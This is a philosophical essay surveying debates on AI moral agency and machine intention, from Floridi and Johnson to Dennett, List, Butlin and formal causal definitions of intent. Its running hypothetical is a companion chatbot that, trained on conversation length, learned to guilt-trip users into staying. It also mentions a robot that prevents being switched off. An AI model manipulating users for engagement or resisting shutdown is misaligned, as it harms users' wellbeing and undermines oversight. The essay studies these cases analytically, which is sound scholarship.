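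Accountability still has practical uses. Floridi goes through the 1992 code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, and finds that nearly all its rules of conduct would make sense for programs. One rule is to be honest, which the chatbot that says "I'll be alone" presumably breaks if it cannot be lonely. For programs that break the rules, he suggests monitoring and modifying them, moving them to a disconnected part of the network, or deleting them without a backup. Antivirus software already does something similar when it repairs, quarantines or deletes an infected file.

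He also asks whether to censure only the copy that did wrong or every copy of the same program. He answers that if all copies will behave alike, the reasons for acting against one apply to all. But copies of a system that learns may come to behave differently if their experiences differ. In the farewell case, correcting only the copy that upset one user would make little sense if every user talks to a chatbot with the same weights.

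The exchange about responsibility ends in partial agreement. Floridi has shown that it can be worth identifying the source of a harm and acting on it even when the source cannot be blamed, but not that every such source that meets his three criteria is a *moral* agent.

### Does agency survive reading the code?

On Floridi's account, MENACE, the matchbox machine that learns noughts and crosses, stops being an agent once an observer looks inside the boxes. In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) use this dependence on the observer to argue against him. They distinguish the user's view of a program from the designer's, and they consider programs controlled by tables, which can be pictured as lists of what to do in each situation. If a program cannot modify its table, they argue, the designer's view shows a difference between it and a human being. They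 conclude that such a program is not a moral agent and that its designer bears full responsibility for what it does.

Grodzinsky and colleagues then consider a program that can rewrite its whole table. They suppose that it meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions and is capable of "learning\*" and "intentionality\*", where the asterisks presumably mark technical versions of the ordinary ideas. They argue that even then the designer keeps strong moral responsibility.

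This last claim is compatible with Floridi's position, since he says that calling a program a moral agent does not relieve its creator of responsibility. The disagreement is about whose view should count when the user's and the designer's differ. When we judge people, we usually accept the better-informed view. Suppose a witness sees a man knock a child over and thinks he did it on purpose. If camera footage then shows that someone had pushed him, she should change her mind. She wouldn't say that he attacked the child at one level of abstraction and not at another. If a system's moral agency disappears when someone learns more about the system, it looks more like a result of ignorance than a basis for moral judgement.

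Floridi replies that neuroscience might one day show how people work, as reading the code shows how software works. This only partly answers the point. Opening MENACE's boxes is supposed to show that it never adapted, but a complete account of a child's brain would explain how she learns to read, not show that she never learned.

He could fix this by saying that a system is adaptable if experience changes how it behaves, whether or not an observer can see the mechanism. MENACE would then still be an agent when its boxes were open, and the chatbot would still be one after the company published its code. He would have to give up much of the role he assigns to levels of abstraction, but moral agency would no longer depend on how much an observer knew.

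Lucas (2012), in *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, argues that no level of abstraction is natural, and that the one Floridi and Sanders choose for moral agency is too artificial and too simple to capture morality. Floridi answers critics of his method by inviting them to propose a better level, saying that mere protest is not an alternative. He adds that explaining agency through freedom and intentionality only explains something obscure by something more obscure. The invitation is fair, but a lack of alternatives would not make his own level right. A critic can reasonably say that a description of moral agency should include whether the agent responds to moral reasons, even if that is harder to observe than whether it changes its rules.

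### Designers, users and the intention to act

Johnson offers the kind of fuller description that Floridi asks for. She takes it from contemporary theories of action, on which behaviour counts as an action, open to moral assessment, only if it meets five conditions:

1. The agent has mental states such as beliefs and desires, including what she calls an "intending to act".
2. It does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
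3. The internal states cause the outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect.
5. The effect is on a moral patient, who can be helped or harmed.

Johnson grants that computers plausibly meet the last four conditions. For example, a computer's internal states can cause it to send a signal that turns off a life-support machine. The dispute is over the first condition, which she explains by imagining that John and Jack have identical beliefs and desires about Mary, who they think is about to do something reprehensible. John picks up a gun and shoots her, but Jack does not. John formed an intending to act, and Johnson locates his freedom in that intending.

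Johnson does not think that unpredictable software is free in this way. She says nobody knows whether a computer's lack of determinism is like a human being's in the morally relevant respect, which she admits is "mysterious" even in people. But if nobody can know whether the two are alike, the reasonable conclusion is that nobody knows whether computers can be moral agents, and Johnson concludes that they never can be. Floridi's complaint about explaining the obscure by the more obscure seems fair.

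Her other argument depends less on freedom. She holds that computers are "moral entities" but not moral agents. Unlike a river, a computer behaves as it does because people designed it to respond to inputs in certain ways and other people put it to use. Whatever it does involves a designer, an artefact and a user, and all three deserve moral scrutiny. She therefore rejects any level of abstraction that hides the people, as studying only the chatbot's replies would hide the company that chose the score.

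One of Johnson's examples is a landmine that kills a child years after a war. Neither the designer nor the soldiers intended to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. Treating the mine as an independent cause, like a falling rock, would hide this. She says the same of a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in them and learns better methods as it goes. Its designer and user may no longer know how it works, but Johnson takes this to mean only that they took a risk, because the program "learns as it was programmed to learn".

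In the farewell case, this analysis directs attention to the people who trained a companion on conversation length without checking how it kept users talking. That seems right, and it is an advantage over any account that considers only the chatbot. But the fact that people made something does not show that it isn't an agent. Parents decide to have children and shape what they become, and the children still become moral agents. Johnson could answer that children have freedom and computers don't, but then the argument about designers and users depends on the mysterious first condition after all. Whether a system can have intentions beyond those its designers and users give it is a question about the software itself.

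Design might also undermine a machine's freedom, as manipulation undermines a person's. Suppose someone secretly implants in Yusuf a desire to harm his neighbour. Yusuf then does what he wants and nobody holds him back, but most people would excuse him because someone else gave him the desire. The philosopher Robert Kane calls this covert nonconstraining control. One could argue that a machine is always in Yusuf's position, since it gets its aims from its design. Random choices would not free it, because the design determines where chance comes in. An ability to rewrite its own code would not free it either, because it would judge the changes by aims it had already received.

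People design companies too, but a company's members have wills of their own and can change its aims. So on this view, a company can be responsible for what it does while a machine cannot, even if they look alike from outside.

The comparison with manipulation has two weak points. Yusuf had a will before anyone interfered with it, whereas the chatbot had none before training, so it is not clear that training overrode anyone's freedom. Designs also vary in how much of a machine's behaviour they fix. In this case, the company chose a score, and training produced the reproaches. If a design left enough open, a machine might have enough freedom to be responsible, but nobody has said how much that would be. In any case, the argument is about responsibility, which Floridi already agrees present machines lack, so he could accept the comparison and still call the chatbot accountable.

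### Consciousness and understanding

Himma and Floridi agree more than their wording suggests. Himma, who ties moral agency to consciousness, uses "accountable" for what Floridi calls "responsible", and both find it pointless to praise or blame a mindless program.

Himma breaks knowledge of right and wrong into several abilities. A moral agent must have moral concepts such as "good" and "wrong", and grasp basic principles, such as that it is wrong to harm people intentionally without a justification. It must also notice the facts that make a principle relevant and apply the principle correctly in clear cases, such as recognizing that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to someone.

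Himma's view that these abilities presuppose consciousness is harder to defend now that chatbots can explain why setting fire to someone is murder. Either some of these abilities do not require consciousness, or the chatbots only appear to have them. His point about praise and blame is more secure. Companies are a possible counterexample, since people blame and boycott them without believing that the company itself feels anything. Himma could reply that blame and boycotts work only because they affect people in the company who have feelings.

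In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) calls algorithms a kind of functional moral zombie, after the zombies of philosophy of mind, imaginary creatures that are physically identical to conscious people but have no experiences. She argues that understanding what it means to inflict pain requires having felt it. In her view, an algorithm may have a weighted list of "values", but it values nothing because it feels nothing, so it cannot act for moral reasons.

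Floridi used zombies to argue, against Véliz's view, that something could be a moral agent without any inner life. Both can find the example convincing, because the zombie still causes good and evil but has nothing at stake in either. Véliz's claim that valuing requires feeling also needs support. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, yet they can understand that it is wrong to hurt others. They have other feelings, such as fear and grief, so they don't disprove the claim that valuing requires some kind of feeling. But they suggest that a person can learn the moral importance of an experience without having had it.

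Stahl argues in *Information, Ethics, and Computers* (2004) that computers lack the understanding that moral agency requires. He concentrates on cognitivist ethics, the theories that treat moral statements as true or false. An agent needs information about a situation to apply such a theory, and Stahl, who defines information as data with meaning, argues that computers have only data. An altar or a crown, for example, is useful only to someone who knows what it means, and people learn such meanings by having bodies and living among others. A computer can store the word "crown" without having learned its meaning in this way.

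Stahl argues that computers would have trouble with the Moral Turing Test, which Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed in 2000, because they do not grasp meaning. In the test, an interrogator talks about morality with a human being and a machine, and the machine counts as a moral agent if interrogators cannot identify it more often than chance. Language models can discuss moral dilemmas fluently, which makes the practical side of Stahl's argument look dated, but it does not refute his claim that computers do not grasp meaning. A model trained on what people have written about grief might write well about it without knowing what grief is.

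Stahl limits his conclusion to computers "in their current form" and asks what they would need to qualify, so his position is more open to revision than Johnson's. It also fits Floridi's later thesis that AI systems have agency without understanding. Stahl and Floridi can agree that the chatbot does not know what loneliness means to the person it is talking to, but they disagree about whether it needs to know this to do something morally bad to her.

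Each of these arguments gives a reason to think that being a moral agent takes more than being the source of a moral evil, and none of Floridi's replies shows otherwise. But none of the arguments shows that a mindless system cannot be the source of a moral evil.

### Is "moral agent" another name for a cause of harm?

If an agent can be accountable without understanding anything or deserving blame, "the chatbot is morally accountable" may mean only that the chatbot caused something bad. Floridi encourages this suspicion when he recommends re-engineering a program that causes evil. He says this is no more a punishment than building higher banks to stop a river from flooding. The comparison is apt, but a river is not a moral agent, and a program doesn't have to be one for people to re-engineer it.

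He can point out that the chatbot, unlike the river, is adaptable. If engineers block the sentence "You're leaving already?", further training on the same score may lead the chatbot to another sentence that makes people feel just as guilty. The engineers would have to change what training rewards. People therefore learn more about how to stop a harm when they know its source is adaptable than when they know only that it is a cause.

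But this is a fact about how the system works, and an engineer can act on it without moral vocabulary. The moral part of the description comes from the harm to the user, and would be the same if a river had caused that harm. Floridi's term does pick out a distinct class of adaptive sources of morally important effects. But "moral agent" is probably not a good name for them, since most people will take it to imply that the thing could have known better.

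Floridi argues that if we use "moral agent" more widely, people will be less tempted to insist on blaming someone, and they will be able to act against a source of evil even when no individual is responsible for it. Part of his reason is that software often comes from large teams, reuses components of uncertain origin and changes over its lifetime, which can make it impossible to find a guilty individual. But people can act against a source of harm without calling it a moral agent. For example, a manufacturer can recall a dangerous toaster before anyone has settled who was at fault. Stahl also reports the worry that people could use a machine's moral status as an excuse to evade their own responsibility. Floridi's theory doesn't excuse them, but a spokesperson who said "the AI was accountable" might not explain that.

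### Two ways round the dispute

In *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, Coeckelbergh (2009) proposes studying how machines appear to people instead of asking what they really are. He argues that nobody has direct access to anyone else's mental states, so people already rely on appearance when they treat one another as moral agents. They also rely on it when they treat pets as having a will. Even a court that asks whether a murderer acted freely can only reconstruct how things looked. He calls the agency and responsibility that people ascribe based on appearance "virtual". He thinks people are justified in ascribing both to non-humans to the extent that the non-humans appear similar to human beings.

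Coeckelbergh's appearance-based account has an advantage over Floridi's criteria because it explains why a humanoid robot strikes people as an agent and a speed bump does not, although both affect people's behaviour. It also limits the consequences of holding a robot responsible, because virtual responsibility should lead at most to virtual blame and punishment. Coeckelbergh adds that judgements based on appearance can still be better or worse, since some reconstructions of a crime are more adequate than others.

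This last point is a problem for Coeckelbergh's account. One reconstruction is ordinarily more adequate than another because it comes closer to what happened. If police discover that a suspect faked his signs of madness, the court should change its verdict, because it was using those signs as evidence of his real state of mind. The farewell case raises a further difficulty, because a company that sells companionship has a commercial reason to make its chatbot appear needy, hurt or affectionate. If appearance justifies ascribing virtual responsibility, the company can make the chatbot seem more responsible by changing the chatbot's tone of voice. Coeckelbergh's account helps explain why the user reacted as she did, but it gives her little guidance on whether her reaction was right.

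Behdadi and Munthe, in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (2020), suggest asking which human practices should include machines. One would ask whether people should hold the chatbot to rules, complain to it, blame it or accept its apologies, without first settling whether it is a moral agent. The answers could differ between practices. There may be good reasons to set standards for how a chatbot responds to a goodbye, and to withdraw it if it breaks them, but no good reason for a user to reproach it.

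The proposal makes the dispute more practical and removes the pressure to give one answer for every purpose. The older questions still matter, because some practices depend on what the participants are like. We can withdraw a chatbot without taking a view about its mind. But suppose the next evening it tells the user that it is sorry for making her feel guilty. A sincere apology expresses remorse, so whether she should accept this one depends partly on whether the chatbot could feel remorse.

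## Does software have intentions of its own?

Johnson grants that a computer's internal states can cause harm, and denies only that any of these states is an "intending to act". Whether she is right depends on what an intention is, and philosophers disagree about that even for people. Some think an intention requires a conscious self, while others think a system can have one if its behaviour fits a certain pattern. In the farewell case, the intention would be to keep the user talking by making her feel guilty. Nobody on the staff had that intention, so if it existed, it belonged to the chatbot or perhaps to the company as a whole.

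### Borrowed meaning and borrowed aims

A shopping list is about milk only because people use the marks on it to stand for milk. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. The shopper's thought about milk has original intentionality, because it is about milk however anyone else interprets it. The American philosopher John Searle held that the symbols in a computer have only derived intentionality, like the list. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, in a room with a rulebook that tells him which Chinese characters to hand out in reply to the ones he receives. People outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker, but the man understands none of the messages. Searle concluded that following a program is never enough for understanding.

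Searle thought mental states are biological, as digestion is. Strasser and Wilby reply in *The AI-Stance* that a living body may be only one way of meeting the conditions for agency. Although a computer simulating a stomach digests nothing, a computer simulating someone adding up a bill does add up the bill. Searle's comparison therefore doesn't settle the matter without a reason to think that intending is more like digesting than like adding.

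Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's output has a literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention lie behind it, and that language models cannot plausibly have them. If this is right, "I'll be alone" was not a lie or even a falsehood, because it stated nothing. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues instead that a model's sentences can be true or false because they get their meaning from the intentions behind its design. The user would have felt guilty either way, because she understood the words as ordinary English.

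As with meaning, one might argue that a machine has only derived intentions, and acts only on aims borrowed from its designers. If so, the chatbot's reproach in the farewell case served the company's aim of longer conversations without expressing any intention to use guilt. No one at the company wanted users to feel guilty. Some of the people whose clinging goodbyes ended up in the training text presumably did want to make someone feel guilty, but they were addressing other people, years earlier.

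### Baker's argument that computers cannot act

The American philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued in 1981 that machines cannot form intentions. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, sets out her argument and answers it. In slightly different words, it runs:

1. Only something that can form intentions is an agent.
2. Only something with an irreducible first-person perspective can form intentions.
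3. Machines have no such perspective.
4. So machines are not agents.

Berkich points out that Baker wants to show that machines *cannot* be agents, so she needs the stronger premise that they necessarily lack a first-person perspective.

The premise about the first-person perspective comes from Héctor-Neri Castañeda, who held that to intend something is to think, with endorsement, "I shall do it". No description can replace the word "I" in that thought. For example, Oedipus can sensibly demand that someone find the killer of Laius, because he does not know that he is the killer. Baker adds that anyone who thinks "I" in this way must be aware of her thoughts as her own, so forming an intention requires self-consciousness.

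Baker argues that machines lack this perspective because they only transform information according to rules, and no amount of third-person information compels a shift to the first person. A chatbot's records might show that the companion model sent a reproach at 11.04, but on her view no quantity of such records would add up to the thought "I did that". She concludes that machines cannot lie, be malevolent or ask questions, since each of these takes an intention. If she is right, a chatbot that writes "You're leaving already?" is not asking a question.

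Berkich thinks it would be rash to answer that robots are conscious. He attacks the premise that intentions require a first-person perspective, using Donald Davidson's account of intention. On that account, someone does A with the intention of doing B if and only if:

- she has a favourable attitude towards doing B;
- she believes that by doing A she will do B;
- this attitude and this belief cause her to do A in the right way.

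The words "in the right way" exclude lucky accidents. In an example that Berkich adapts from Davidson, Smith wants to fly to London, England, but boards a plane marked "London" that is going to London, Ontario. A hijacker then quietly diverts it to England, so Smith gets what he intended, but only by chance.

Davidson doesn't mention thinking "I" in his account. Baker could object that Smith must still believe that *he himself* will get to London. Berkich answers that a system can have a belief about something that is in fact itself without thinking of it as itself. For example, a robot could plan a route using a dot on a map that stands for its own position. He adds that people often act too fast for Castañeda's inner speech. A caveman who paused to think "I shall climb this tree" would probably lose the race against a sabre-toothed tiger. Baker later allowed that a dog can reason from its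 own point of view about where it buried a bone, although it has no concept of itself.

Berkich also says Baker's idea of programming is too narrow. She seems to have in mind a clockwork toy car that follows a route cut into a plastic disk, where all the information guiding the car comes from whoever cut the disk. But a machine can gather information with sensors and learn by trial and error, and some programs evolve or write other programs. Mission control gave the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity their destinations, but the rovers mapped the ground and chose their own routes.

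This second reply is weaker than the first. Baker claims that third-person information never compels a shift to the first person, and that claim applies equally to information from a programmer and from a camera. Learning helps Berkich's argument only once he has shown that intentions don't require an irreducible "I". His case for that seems good, since otherwise dogs and hurried people would have no intentions. But he admits that someone still has to show that a computer can have beliefs and favourable attitudes.

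Davidson thought that animals could not have intentions. As Strasser and Wilby explain, he held that beliefs come only in large, coherent networks, so someone who intends to pour a cup of coffee must also believe that coffee is a liquid, that liquids pour, and so on. Strasser and Wilby object that infants and animals take part in shared activities without such networks, and that children acquire the networks gradually. A language model can explain what coffee is, why lonely people cling and why guilt makes someone stay, so it can make far more connected claims than a Mars rover can. But it is unclear whether the model believes any of these claims, and whether such a belief caused the reproach. Training could have made the reproach likely without producing any state that amounts to the belief "this will keep her here".

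### Intentions as patterns, or as states inside

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett attributed beliefs and desires to a system on the basis of how it behaves. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do. From the intentional stance, one assumes that it has beliefs and desires and will act sensibly on them. Dennett counts anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" as an intentional system, in a line that List (2021) quotes in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. Philosophers call this kind of theory interpretationism. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) state it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour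 well. They stress that such a theory does not require consciousness.

The rule "it switches on below 20 degrees" predicts everything a thermostat does, so we gain nothing by adding that it wants the room to be at 20 and believes that it is at 18. A chess program is different, because a player who has never seen its code can often predict its moves by assuming that it wants her queen. The companion chatbot may be different too. If it wants the user to stay, we can expect it to try something else when the reproach fails, such as asking about tomorrow's job interview. If it behaves like this in many kinds of conversation, an interpretationist should say that it wants her to stay.

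One objection is that this makes desires too dependent on ignorance, since an engineer who could calculate each reply from the weights would not need the hypothesis. An interpretationist can answer that the pattern exists even if the engineer doesn't need it, just as a traffic jam exists even if someone could predict each car's movement separately. Interpretationism handles this objection better than Floridi's account of MENACE, in which agency disappears once someone opens the boxes.

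For List, an intentional agent must have representational states, which encode how things are, and motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be. It must also be able to act on its environment on the basis of both. For example, he goes to the kitchen because he wants tea and believes there is some there. Being interpretable as an agent is good evidence that a system meets these conditions, but it isn't the same as meeting them.

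List models artificial agents on group agents, which are organised bodies, such as firms and states, that pursue goals of their own. Economists explain firms as profit-maximisers, and List argues that if they cannot explain a firm's behaviour without treating it as an agent, they have a provisional reason to think it is one. He applies the same reasoning to AI. A firm's attitudes are made up, in some complicated way, of what its members think and do, whereas a designer's attitudes only help to cause those of an AI system. List therefore thinks that an AI system, once in operation, can be even more independent of people than a firm is.

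Under List's theory, we can say that the company in the farewell case intends longer conversations, since its choice of score is hard to explain otherwise. We cannot yet say that it intends to make users feel guilty, because nothing it did requires that explanation. That would change if an internal report showed that the reproaches raised revenue and the company's procedures then protected them. Whether the chatbot itself intends anything depends, on this theory, on what is inside it.

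The thermostat is awkward for List because, on a generous reading, it meets all three of his conditions. It has a metal strip that bends with the temperature, a dial that sets the target, and a switch that connects them to the heating. List can deny that a bent strip encodes anything like a belief, but then he needs to explain what would count as encoding one.

### What reinforcement learning adds

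Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, uses a system's history to distinguish action from other behaviour. He starts from the theory of Fred Dretske, who held that a behaviour is an action when learning has connected it to an internal state because of what that state indicates. For example, a bird has a visual state that occurs when red pellets are in front of it. If pecking in that state brings food, the bird learns to do so, and for Dretske the pecking is then governed by a thought about red pellets. A thermostat also has an internal state that indicates something, the temperature, but on this theory its behaviour is not an action because it did not learn to respond to that state.

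Butlin objects that Dretske's theory also makes an agent of AlexNet, a program that learned to sort images into 1,000 categories. AlexNet learned to respond selectively to pictures of pandas, but it isn't trying to achieve anything. Butlin therefore proposes that an entity is an agent if and only if:

- at least some of its outputs depend on which input it receives, and learning is part of the process that made them do so; and
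- this process is sensitive to instrumental value, which means that information about how outputs affect later inputs influences it, and that its function is to increase a specific kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

His main example of an agent is a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. It keeps an estimate, *Q(s, a)*, of the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error

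R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where *R* is the reward it has just received, *s′* is the new situation, *a′* is the best action there and *γ* is a number that gives later rewards less weight.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a companion learns in this way and gets one point for each minute of conversation. "Sleep well" gets one point and ends the conversation. A reproach gets nothing at first, because the user hesitates, but it leads to a situation in which she apologises, which the program already estimates to be worth 10. If *γ* is 0.9 and the estimate for the reproach starts at 0, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The program moves its estimate halfway, to 4.5, which is higher than its estimate for "Sleep well". It has learned to give up an immediate reward for a larger one later.

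Butlin also accepts a cruder method than this formula. It adds up all the reward that followed each action, which is closer to scoring a chatbot on how long the conversation lasted. But it matters how much of the interaction the score covers. If raters score each reply on its own, the model may learn to choose early words in a reply for the sake of later ones, but it does not learn to choose a reply for its effect on what the user says next. In the farewell case, the score covers the whole conversation, so the model learned to influence the user's next message too.

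In 2022, Butlin argued that language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents, because their predictions during that training do not affect the text that comes next. His conclusion does not apply to the companion or to models that developers now train by reinforcement learning to carry out long tasks. He also thought that a hypothetical chatbot could take instrumental actions if it predicted how a user would respond to each possible reply, evaluated the conversations that could follow and chose accordingly.

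Butlin's emphasis on history has a strange consequence. Suppose a second company trains its own companion to imitate transcripts of the first companion. Both say "I'll be alone" in the same circumstances, but on Butlin's account only the original performs an action by saying it, because the copy did not learn from the effects of its replies. Someone who thinks agency depends on a system's present make-up will disagree. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), for example, uses "agent" for a system whose internal architecture makes it capable of agency. On that definition, the two companions could have the same status if they worked the same way internally.

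I think the chatbot's history explains why the reproach became likely, but its present make-up determines whether anything in it aims at making her stay. A theory of intention has to be based on that make-up, even if the history helps to explain it.

### From agency to acting for reasons

The Atari program acts on stored estimates and never works out what will happen next. Computer scientists call such a program model-free. A model-based program uses a representation of its environment to look ahead and compare outcomes. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems which look ahead can reasonably be said to act for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines all agents by a similar ability, the capacity to model what would result from their possible actions.

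This may ask too much, since people also act out of habit. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) compares model-free programs to System 1, psychologists' term for fast, automatic human thinking. We rarely ask which kind of thinking produced a person's act, because most adults use both and we consider them capable of intent either way. A driver who brakes for a cyclist without deliberating still brakes intentionally. But the driver could also explain why they braked and stop doing it if it no longer helped, and a program that only looks up actions has no comparable ability. So the comparison shows that intending doesn't require deliberating each time, but not that a system could intend without ever being able to deliberate.

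Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, thinks that looking ahead is not enough for acting for reasons either. He replaces the single question "is it an agent?" with five dimensions that can vary separately:

- Goal-directedness is a tendency to seek or maintain certain states in many different situations. At a higher level, the system represents outcomes and their values separately and chooses by comparing them.
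- Autonomy is the ability to act without someone else starting the activity and, at a higher level, to rely on what one has learned more than on what a designer supplied.
- Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else in between.
- Planning is the ability to make decisions that depend on one another over time, based on learned instrumental relations.
- Intentionality, in Dung's special sense, is the ability to act for reasons.

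Dung says that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs that it can combine and revise in light of evidence, and if it can reflect on its reasons as reasons and endorse or reject them. He leaves open whether a system could act for reasons without meeting all these conditions. These abilities do not require consciousness by definition, though he allows that they may require it in fact.

Dung rates plain chatbots low on autonomy and efficacy because they wait for a prompt and produce only text. The farewell case suggests that his test for efficacy is too narrow for manipulation. He assumes that a person reads the text and then acts on the world. But when a chatbot manipulates someone, that person is the part of the world it affects, and a sentence can be enough to do it. Chatbots that browse the web and send messages by themselves score higher on both dimensions anyway.

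Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, also reject a single threshold for agency. They argue that some AI systems, though unlike human adults, are social agents because they respond to social norms and can change relationships between people. This fits the companion well, but something can take part in social life without intending its effects. On either account, a chatbot can be an agent to a considerable degree and still lack the intention the user complains of.

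The table applies the criteria to four systems. Where an author did not discuss a system, the entry gives what the criterion seems to imply.

| Criterion | Thermostat | Atari program | Model trained only to predict text | Companion in the farewell case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker: can think "I shall do this" | No | No | No | No |
| Dennett: beliefs and desires make it predictable | They add nothing | Yes | Yes, as aiming to predict text | Yes, if it finds new ways to delay her |
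| List: acts on states that represent facts and goals | Only on a generous reading | Probably | Unclear what its goals would be | Depends on what is inside it |
| Butlin: learned its outputs for their later effects | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dung: has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons | No | No | Unclear | Unclear |

The entries marked "unclear" might become clearer as systems change. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, treats reinforcement learning as the basis of agency in artificial systems and illustrates this with a step-by-step answer to a puzzle about how many sisters someone has. Floridi once used a failure on a similar puzzle as evidence that language models understand nothing. A companion that writes out its reasoning before it replies might write "she feels guilty when I mention being alone, so I will mention it". If that sentence guided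 the reply, and the companion could reconsider it, Dung would have good grounds for saying that the companion acted for a reason. A sceptic would do better to argue, as Baker does, that no such reasoning amounts to an intention unless the reasoner has a self than to rely on chatbots being unable to produce it.

### Whose wish is it when a character wants her to stay?

A companion app gives its chatbot a name and a personality, so the wish for the user to stay could belong to at least two things: the character and the language model that produces the character's words. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, observes that people converse for reasons, such as wanting to know something and believing that the other person may know it. The chatbot may have said "I'll be alone" because it wanted the user to stay, or because it was producing what a lonely partner would say. It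 may also have had no reason.

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has argued that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character. He illustrates this with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it. A chatbot may answer every question sensibly without having settled on an object. If someone regenerates its final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, always consistent with its earlier answers. Shanahan likens the model to an improviser who could still become any of several characters, with no single set of beliefs and desires behind the words.

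The game is no longer a reliable illustration, because a chatbot that keeps private notes can write down an object at the start and stick to it. Shanahan's main point does not depend on the game. A model can write convincing dialogue for a jealous husband without being jealous, or write "I'll be alone" without wanting company. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) develops the related idea that dealing with a chatbot is a form of make-believe.

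Interpretationists can accept much of this. They can agree that the character is lonely only in the fiction and still ask whether the model has desires of its own, such as a desire to play the part well. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine what language models represent and whether they are disposed to act, and argue that the models meet key conditions in several leading theories of representation. But an intention requires more than representation, as the detective's list in Anscombe's supermarket example shows. A model could accurately represent the user's guilt because the story requires it, without trying to make her feel guilty.

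Suppose an actor playing a con man tricks another character out of her savings. Nobody has lost any money, and the actor intended only to give a performance. But if he telephones a real woman and, still in character, persuades her to send him money, he can't excuse himself by saying that only the con man wanted it. The companion's user is more like the woman on the telephone, because her guilt and her lost twenty minutes are real even if the character's loneliness isn't. The actor is to blame, though, because he knows the woman isn't part of the play. The model may not know this about the user, in which case its performance would have real effects that nobody performing it intended.

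The company cannot use the character as an excuse either. If it told the model to play someone who can't bear to be left, it chose a character who would predictably make people feel guilty, and the intention behind that choice would be the company's. In the farewell case it gave no such instruction. Training selected the clinging lines because they kept people talking, which also makes it doubtful that the model was only playing a part. A model that was only playing a lonely character would sometimes sulk and end the conversation, as lonely people do, while a model with an aim of its own would avoid lines that end conversations, even when they suited the character.

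The difference would be easier to see if the same model played several characters, such as a cheerful fitness coach and a strict Latin teacher. Neither character has a reason to be hurt by a goodbye. If the coach always remembered one more exercise when the user tried to leave, and the teacher always found one more mistake to correct, their personalities would not explain why both delayed the user. The best explanation would be that the model itself had an aim, at least by the standards of Dennett and List.

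## How could an intention be detected in a program?

Suppose the companion chatbot in the farewell case knew that the user would stay for another twenty minutes whatever it wrote. If it then wrote "Sleep well", that would suggest that it normally reproaches people to make them stay. If it still reproached her, it probably had some other reason. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build a formal definition of intention on this idea. They want to test AI systems for intentions without having to settle whether words like "believes" and "intends" apply to machines.

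In their simplest version, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had it been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. They imagine a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy someone else's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want the fire, so destroying the car was a side effect.

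Steps on the way to a goal also pass this test. A robot that has to fetch coffee needs to get beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off too soon. It could skip any step that was already taken care of, so it intends all of them.

### Several reasons, and luck

The idea comes from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), which points out that the simple test fails when someone has more than one sufficient reason to act. For example, Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead, and either death would be enough reason for him to do it. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. Because he would plant it in either case, the simple test implies that he intended neither death.

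Their solution is to find the smallest set of outcomes that, if settled in advance, would leave Louis with no reason to plant the bomb. That set contains both deaths, so he intended both. It has to be the smallest set because otherwise one could add any side effect, such as the broken windows, and call that intended too.

Ward and colleagues add a condition that excludes outcomes reached by luck. They describe a program that recommends videos and scores a point whenever someone keeps watching. Some users fall asleep with the app running, which also earns the point. The program didn't intend to earn those points, because those users would have "watched" whatever it recommended. So an agent can intend an outcome in some circumstances and get the same outcome by luck in others.

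### The causal diagram

To make this exact, Ward and colleagues use a diagram called a structural causal influence model. It contains the agent's decision, the events that may follow and the agent's utility, which is the number it is trying to make as large as possible. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another. For the farewell case, the diagram could have these arrows:

- message → guilt → staying → score
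- message → score (a small bonus for brevity)
- guilt → later sadness

Some factors are also left to chance, such as whether a user is in a hurry. Ward and colleagues call a complete specification of these factors a setting. The setting and the agent's policy (its rule for choosing) together determine everything else in the diagram.

Let π be the policy that the agent follows, π′ an alternative, *U* the utility, *Y* a set of outcomes and *W* a set of settings. The agent intended the outcomes *Y* in the settings *W* if

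E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed in W as π would make it],

where E stands for the average over all settings. In addition, neither *Y* nor *W* may contain anything that one could remove while keeping the inequality true. (In the full definition, each outcome in *Y* can have its own set of settings.)

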